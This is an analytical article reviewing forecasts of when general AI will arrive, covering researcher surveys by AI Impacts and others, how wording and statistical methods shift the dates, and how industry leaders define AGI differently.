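| Largest AI company's annual revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what company leaders say will happen in six months will take six to eighteen.

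Benjamin Todd has a stake in how these forecasts are judged. He helped found 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that has urged people to work on the risks of AI, and he writes a newsletter about AGI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He is now assessing his own claims as well as theirs. He also chose the comparisons, and he had to interpret some loose statements in his 2025 article to treat them as forecasts. But he reports his own misses prominently. Of the five formal forecasts he counts, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

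His verdict on company leaders is generous. Something promised in six months that arrives in eighteen has taken three times as long, and if a five-year forecast slipped by the same factor, the wait would be fifteen years. Their forecasts can also be hard to score. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *2025 in AI predictions* criticizes this for sounding like a forecast of prize-winning discoveries when it may refer only to tasks that such people could finish in hours or days, or perhaps weeks.

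How accurate forecasters appear also depends on what is measured. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Nobody else had checked the analysis thoroughly. Todd's list relies heavily on benchmarks, which may make forecasters seem more prone to underestimate progress than they were in general. He notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

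Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 32 milestones that AI researchers had dated in a 2016 survey and judges their forecasts "just right" on the whole, although language had progressed faster than they forecast and robotics more slowly.

Todd gives two reasons for his slowness. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he bet on a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the new rate continued. He also misread benchmark scores. At the low end of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. Progress therefore looks negligible until shortly before scores become high.

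### What do these errors imply for the date of general AI?

People who underestimated the pace of AI should probably bring their date for general AI forward, but how far depends on how they arrived at it. A forecast with dated steps is the simplest to adjust. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of the scenario's speed, that step would take 26 to 33 months and fall between June 2027 and January 2028. This assumes the remaining steps are no harder than those already taken. Kokotajlo and Lifland evidently doubt this, since both of their medians for an automated coder are later.

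The inference is weaker for other forecasters. Most of the misses in the table probably have one cause, the faster progress since 2024, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. If that progress slowed, forecasters who had just adjusted to it could overestimate progress on every question at once. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the early questions also had no clear relation to their views about the long-term danger from AI, so picking the best short-term forecasters doesn't settle the longer-term dispute.

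A milestone may also arrive early because it needed less general intelligence than people thought. Chess was one such milestone, and reading medical scans seems to have been another. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Programs did become very good at spotting some diseases in images, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals still employ them in large numbers.

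Researchers seem to forecast milestones and general AI largely separately. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers with one from 2016. The date by which they expected an AI to write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, but their date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. These forecasts could be consistent if researchers thought novels had turned out to be easier than expected and the rest of human work had not. It may also be that few of them had a particular basis for the second date.

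Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the latter was true of most dates. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets feedback on when general AI will arrive until it does. They also distinguished "grind", meaning progress from steady work and money, from insight, which they thought nobody could schedule. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2012 they took its age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved.

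Fourteen years later, Alpöge and Claude proved it. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, and he had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027 at 7%. In mathematics, at least, enough laborious work seems to have produced the insight. If the same happens in AI research, where testing a new idea often requires an expensive experiment, then forecasts that assume a wait for a breakthrough put human-level AI too late.

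## What dates do surveys of AI researchers give?

Armstrong and Sotala could study only people who had chosen to publish a prediction. A survey also reaches researchers who have no striking prediction to publish, and it gives them a definition to work from. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

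### High-level machine intelligence

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which respondents were told is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". AI Impacts told them to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, to consider what is feasible rather than what people have adopted, and to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

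This is a much stricter standard than matching people across most kinds of intellectual work. "Every task" includes wiring a house and removing an appendix. "More cheaply" excludes some things that AI already does well. For instance, Astra's nearly perfect run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about ten times as much per game as human testers were paid. A researcher's date for HLMI should therefore usually be later than their date for general AI in the looser sense. But the definition requires only that HLMI be feasible, not that it be in use, so HLMI could exist for years before it replaced most workers.

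Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves into an aggregate forecast. The headline date is the year in which that forecast reaches 50%.

### The dates since 2012

Other researchers have run similar surveys with somewhat easier milestones. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, used the same milestone in 2017. In 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

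| Asked | Survey | Who answered | Respondents | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Four groups, including people at general-AI conferences and highly cited AI researchers | 170 | Most professions | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh | Authors at AI conferences | 200 | Most professions | 2061 |
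| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 |

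The respondent numbers are for whole surveys, and fewer people answered each question. In 2023, for example, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave dates for HLMI, because AI Impacts assigned many questions at random to keep the survey short.

Differences in who answered probably explain why researchers look much more pessimistic in 2016 than in 2013 in the first row. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on general AI, where 65% of the people they approached replied. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers replied. The median date was 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for the most-cited researchers.

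The date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from four more conferences and journals, which could have changed the result even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this and found that authors from the old and new venues held similar views.

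It is less clear what the researchers changed their minds about. AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks also included in 2016, 15 had later dates than they did then. Since HLMI can't arrive until machines can do the last remaining task, researchers may have become more hopeful about difficult tasks not on the list. Or perhaps ChatGPT changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

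Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same pace, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. The median wait calculated this way was 19 years, compared with 24 years when they asked directly about HLMI. A shorter wait is to be expected, because one area can reach human level before all the others do. The calculation also does not account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% in the first.

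### The latest answers are from December 2024

AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the date of 2042 and compares it with earlier rounds. The forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. (Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059 rather than 2060. Grace and colleagues put that forecast at 37 years, which also leads to 2059, so the difference is probably rounding.)

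Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, 21 months before the results were published. The first reasoning models were only a few months old then, and the gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all came later. A news story that presents 2042 as researchers' current view is therefore wrong, or at least unsupported.

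Researchers brought their date forward in each of the last two rounds, but they may not give a much earlier one now. On Metaculus, where members can revise their forecasts at any time, the median date for the first general AI system was slightly later in July 2026 than at the end of 2024, despite a year and a half of new models. However, that question has odd criteria, and most Metaculus members are not AI researchers.

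The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is much newer, but it used a definition that is easier to meet: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the 103 respondents thought such a system already existed. Another 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer is therefore just inside the three-to-five-year group, or roughly 2029 to 2031. With so few respondents, a few different answers could have moved the median to within two years.

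### How far individual researchers disagree

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* plots individual respondents' forecasts from the 2022 survey as curves. The curves cover nearly the whole chart, so for almost any year and probability, at least one respondent held roughly that view. Grace and colleagues explain that the 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one because more people responded. The larger sample let them measure the average view more precisely, but individual views had not converged.

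The 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, only four years ahead. In the previous round, the 10% date was 2029. The typical researcher may have given a lower chance, because a few high answers can raise an average. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 82%, the average is 10%. Since HLMI includes all physical work, a 10% chance by 2027 was a bold forecast. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of work done at a computer. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

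Experts disagree about narrower milestones too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts thought AI had at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. The optimistic quarter now look right, although Alpöge helped to find the solution and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised it.

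Some of the disagreement is geographic. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, AI Impacts' paper on the 2016 round, reports that the Asian group expected HLMI in 30 years (2046) and the North American group in 74 (2090). Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The two groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so it is unlikely to reflect different technical information. General attitudes to technology, or how people understood the question, may matter more.

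### An expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, surveyed its standing panel of experts, including economists and computer scientists, in April and May 2026. Its definition of general AI was demanding in a different way from HLMI. The AI must outperform at least 90% of the professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, which includes law and accounting but not plumbing or surgery.

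In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The "if" matters, because 2050 is not the year by which the experts think general AI is as likely as not. Suppose one person held both of the median expert's views. By 2050 that person would put the chance at

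0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The conditional chance has to reach 62.5% for the overall chance to be 50%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. It reaches that level some time after 2050, and how long after depends on the rest of the person's curve.

The experts' date is surprisingly late. It is at least eight years later than the date from AI Impacts' latest round, even though the experts answered 16 months after that round's respondents and did not have to consider physical work. The two groups include different kinds of people, and an economist may give more weight than a machine-learning researcher to how slowly past technologies spread. Most of the panel also has to agree that the AI has appeared, which could take years after it does. The two organisations also combine individual answers differently. Because of these differences, we cannot tell from the two dates whether experts in general have become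 more or less optimistic.

Experts who give a late date for general AI can still expect AI to have large effects before then. In 2025 the median member of the panel expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century".

The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a shorter-term question. It used METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028 for the same 50% chance, and the median member of the public gave 2037. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, at least on the Mathematical Olympiad.

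All three groups probably underestimated progress in 2026. They forecast 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured about 3 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### Who answers the surveys?

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

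AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys that invited more than 20,000 people typically had a rate of about 10%. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but it will be biased if people with one view reply more often than people with another. For example, a survey might go to 20,000 researchers, half of whom expect HLMI before 2045. If 12% of that half reply and only 8% of the other half do, 1,200 replies will give a date before 2045 and 800 will not. The result would be that 60% of researchers expect HLMI before 2045, and a larger sample with the same two response rates would give the same wrong figure.

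Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024) that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Some also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher believes. His main complaint was about the questions on risk, but the survey's date will be too early if researchers who doubt that HLMI will ever exist tend to refuse.

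AI Impacts took several steps to prevent this sort of bias and to look for it:

- It wrote to every author it could contact, offered payment and sent reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".
- It counted how many people gave up. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.
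- In 2022 it tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI risk. They made no systematic difference to the response rate.
- It looked up details of people who had not replied in 2023. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84% of it.

The last check suggests how large a bias could be. Suppose 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia (an invented figure). At 84% of the overall response rate, they would make up about 34% of respondents. If this group expected HLMI 44 years sooner than everyone else, which was its gap with North Americans in 2016, correcting the imbalance would make the average date about three years earlier. This bias would be small compared with the disagreement between individuals, and in the opposite direction to the one implied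 by Dietterich's complaint.

There is little direct evidence about why people decline to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave them a link to explain why, but only twelve used it. Two of them objected to what they thought such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts also cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who don't reply have reasons connected with their opinions.

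AI Impacts' strongest test for response bias concerns the risk of extinction. AI Impacts excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median risk was still 5%, so people who worry about AI were not producing that figure. The test is weaker evidence about dates, because excitement about AI can lead people to reply even if the dangers don't interest them. Even if everyone replied, one bias would remain, since people who expect a field to achieve great things are more likely to join it.

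The survey probably also has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts attributes this to these companies publishing less and less at the six venues where it finds people to survey. Their staff see new models before anyone else, and their leaders expect faster progress than the median expert. They also have a financial interest in believing that general AI is near.

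Adding more company staff to the sample would probably not change the date very much. Suppose they made up a tenth of the sample, the current sample had none, and all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2042. The aggregate chance of HLMI by that year would rise from 50% to 55%, since 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%. AI Impacts counts every respondent equally, so anyone who thinks that company staff know far more than other researchers would have to give their answers extra weight.

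## How much do the survey dates depend on the wording and the arithmetic?

The AI Impacts dates discussed so far are for HLMI, machines that can do every task. In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked other researchers about machines that can do every job, and their 50% dates were 56 to 104 years later.

AI Impacts calls this milestone full automation of labor (FAOL). It counts a job as automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". The instructions about human advantages and feasibility were the same as for HLMI. The dates below come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) for the latest.

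| Round | 50% date for HLMI (all tasks) | 50% date for FAOL (all occupations) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Researchers put FAOL generations later than HLMI, but the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as reading scans, cutting, stitching, deciding when to stop, and coordinating all of these. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job. The same reasoning applies to other jobs, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

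Different people answered the two questions, so no researcher had to contradict themselves to produce this result. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a gap this large in every round is very unlikely to be chance.

### What could explain the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, and according to Portfolio it was still unclear after the latest round. But the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions, and we can at least check how large an effect each difference would need to have.

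Only the people who answered about HLMI had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The others could allow for a world war, say, which would make their dates later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 curves by AI Impacts' own method. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. If disruption were the whole difference, and prevented automation altogether, then

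chance of FAOL = chance of HLMI × chance of no disruption

The chance of no disruption by 2051 would have to be below 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers on average expect science to suffer a disaster that soon. The figures for 2110 don't fit either. The curves are then at 50% and 80%, which would put the chance of no disruption at 62.5%, but that chance can't rise over time. The missing assumption may explain some of the gap, but probably not much.

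The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, people had to date the automation of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and date that too. Someone who has just written 2150 for the last job is unlikely to write 2050 for all of them. The HLMI group was not prompted to think of the hardest task and may have pictured a fairly typical one.

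Thinking about individual jobs could greatly change a respondent's date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Suppose twenty difficult jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by a certain year. If the chances are independent, the chance that all twenty are automatable is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The real figure should be higher, because one advance would help with many jobs. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the job questions for half of the FAOL group.

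People may also think of a task as something with a clear beginning and end, like a benchmark problem, but associate an occupation with a person whom others trust and can blame. Telling them to ignore the advantages of being human may not change that. But the word "occupation" can't by itself explain such late dates. Among respondents asked for a probability for 2043, the median answer was 50% for retail salespeople, 30% for HLMI and only 2% for FAOL. Researchers could easily imagine a machine doing a whole job, but they seem to have had trouble with whichever jobs they thought would be last.

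Adamczewski also found that opinions about FAOL split into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, many people's curves are near 0% and many others are near 100%, but there is no comparable split for HLMI. Perhaps one camp treats FAOL as roughly the same as HLMI, while the other is thinking of a particular job that it expects machines will hardly ever do.

The FAOL date deserves more trust if the job questions make people think harder, but the HLMI date does if those questions fix people's attention on odd cases, such as priests. The surveys don't show which effect the questions have, yet readers mostly hear about HLMI. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

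Even careful readers mix up the wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions the 69-year gap but describes HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. That is Müller and Bostrom's milestone, which is much easier than the one AI Impacts used, so the gap looks less puzzling than it is.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

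AI Impacts also varies the form of its questions about dates. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they estimate how many years it will be until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half get the fixed-years framing, in which they estimate the probability that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

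Both framings ask for points on the same curve, so they should give about the same result. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) when people named years and 2057 (34 years away) when they named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

The raw answers already show this difference, so the curve fitting didn't create it. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median didn't reach 50% until the question about 40 years.

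Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. This may be because that framing makes doubt easier to express. Someone who thinks HLMI will never exist can enter 0% for all three periods, but has no sensible number of years to enter for a 90% chance. Some people evidently entered enormous numbers, since the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000.

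Wording can have much larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, Grace and colleagues accept that if a seemingly unimportant change moves the answers this much, even the combined answer to one version of the question is not an accurate guide.

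### From three answers to one curve

The published dates also depend on arithmetic that the respondents never see. It goes like this:

1. Each person's answers give three points on a graph of probability against time.
2. A program fits a gamma curve to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at 0% on the date of the survey and rises towards 100%. Two numbers determine its shape, and the program chooses them to make the total squared error at the three points as small as possible.
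3. For every year, the program averages the heights of all the individual curves, which gives the aggregate forecast.

The weakness of the second step is that a curve with two adjustable numbers can usually match two points but not three. Adamczewski shows a case in which someone gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns a one-in-ten doubt into one in 5,000. By his informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Surprisingly, this hardly matters. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined curve barely moved. (He developed the replacement curves himself and keeps their details private, but he published the fitted results, and several standard types of curve made little difference either.)

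The averaging has more influence. Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, a 60% and a 5% chance by 2050. The average is

(90% + 60% + 5%) / 3 = 51.7%

so the aggregate forecast passes 50% at about 2050. The median person, the one who said 60%, passed 50% some time earlier.

By 2100 the first two people might be at 100% and the third still at 5%. The average would then be 68%, and it couldn't reach 80% until the third person's curve reached 40%. A minority of firm doubters can therefore keep the average from reaching high probabilities for centuries, which is why the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. In the early years, a few enthusiasts' high answers raise the average above the median.

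Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight than an ordinary average does. If two people forecast 1% and 10%, and the first lowers their forecast to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% would make the result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use this method without first deciding how far to trim their answers.

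### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski's own version of the 2023 results, which AI Impacts published in December 2024, takes the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. It also combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, giving the two questions equal weight.

| Answers and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
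| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation by the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because he combined the two questions. For each question on its own, his method gives nearly the same 50% date as the original method. Using the median mainly makes the forecast look more confident, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. He chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

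He is moderately confident about combining the questions. He argues that people will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and that if they are given two, they will pick the one they like. He also points out that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, so it can't object in principle to combining different framings.

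This is a reasonable reply, but the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings concern the same milestone by definition, while respondents may see HLMI and FAOL as different milestones. If they do, 2073 combines answers to two different questions. The date also depends on giving HLMI and FAOL equal weight. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so counting every answer once would have brought the date closer to 2047.

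A post on the forum LessWrong presented the reanalysis under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is partly right, since the later FAOL dates had received so little attention. But Adamczewski used the same answers from October 2023, so the move to 2073 is not evidence that researchers changed their minds.

The change he is most confident about is showing the range of individual forecasts around the combined curve, which doesn't affect the date. The middle half of his sample runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of this spread comes from different wordings rather than different beliefs, so it probably overstates how much researchers disagree. For a short summary, he recommends giving two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, because a single year hides the uncertainty.

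### When a share of votes became a probability

The wording of a question can also change after people have answered it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. On average, they predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

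The institute's report presented these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios. After another reader raised doubts, the commentator titotal published a full explanation of the mistake, which was to treat a predicted share of votes as a probability. Someone who is certain that a candidate will get 45% of the vote in a two-way race gives that candidate no chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most will choose another one.

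The report had also left out the words about the closest match. The world in 2030 could resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without any new cure for cancer, so even a real probability that this scenario is the closest match would not be the probability that everything in it happens.

The institute corrected both problems. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The figure is unchanged, but nobody can convert it into a probability, because the institute didn't ask how confident people were in their predictions. The panel's 2026 forecast for general AI doesn't have this problem, because the experts gave a probability.

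### Comparing answers to the same question

A change in the survey dates over time is easier to trust than the dates themselves, provided that the question stays the same. If the wording makes everyone's answers too late by a similar proportion in each round, the direction of change will still be right. AI Impacts says the questions have been almost identical in every round.

The researchers asked about HLMI and those asked about FAOL gave dates more than half a century apart, but both groups' estimates of the wait shrank by similar proportions. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, so both fell by about 35%. In the next round, the waits fell again, by 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL.

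Grace and colleagues also compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts of only the respondents who had named years, so that a different mix of framings couldn't explain the change. The shift was statistically significant for both milestones. Even the later of the two HLMI forecasts from the 2023 framings, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

People may understand the same wording differently from one survey to the next. After ChatGPT, for example, "unaided machines" may have made respondents think of a different kind of machine. The answers to the two questions also changed in opposite directions. From 2016 to 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, so we can't tell from these surveys whether researchers became more or less optimistic about automation in those years.

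## Why do informed forecasters still disagree by decades?

Survey wording can't explain all of the disagreement about when general AI will arrive, because forecasters who choose their own wording disagree too. They often use the same term to mean different things, so a date means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

### Where prominent forecasters stand

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he means an artificial agent able to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", able to do everything a human mind can, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. He gave a similar minimal definition in an older interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,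 describing a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". He was still comfortable with the 50% estimate in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and he reportedly raised it to 65% in November.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the company with him, set a much higher standard in January 2026. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that the system must have all the cognitive abilities people have, so it should be able to produce something like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also required the physical skill of an elite athlete, and estimated that such a system was five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October his estimate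 was two to three years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks AI like this could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out", so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

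Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have recently claimed that general AI already exists, according to CNA, but Legg called those claims premature. OpenAI's Sam Altman was less direct in late 2025. As Kantrowitz recalls, Altman called AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that it had already "whooshed by". Hassabis replied that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised neural networks, disagrees with all of them. Marcus (2026) writes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, "We won't see AGI this decade", but he doesn't say when we will. Forecasts that put it decades away come mostly from surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

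| Who | When they said it | What has to exist | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI: most people's ordinary cognitive tasks | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Legg | Same forecast | Full AGI: everything a human mind can do | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI: millions of minds better than any Nobel winner | Perhaps 2027–2028, perhaps much later |
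| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | The same as Hassabis in January | Not this decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

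### One forecaster, three dates

Suppose somebody has the following expectations (the years are invented):

- AI will do most people's ordinary mental work by 2028.
- It will match the greatest scientists and artists by 2034.
- It will do every physical job, including surgery and plumbing, better and more cheaply than people by 2048.

This person should say that general AI will arrive in 2028 under Legg's minimal definition, in 2034 under his full definition, and in 2048 under AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The same beliefs lead to dates twenty years apart because each definition is met only when AI has the last of the abilities it requires.

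Uncertainty makes long definitions later still, because having every ability by a given year is less likely than having any particular one.

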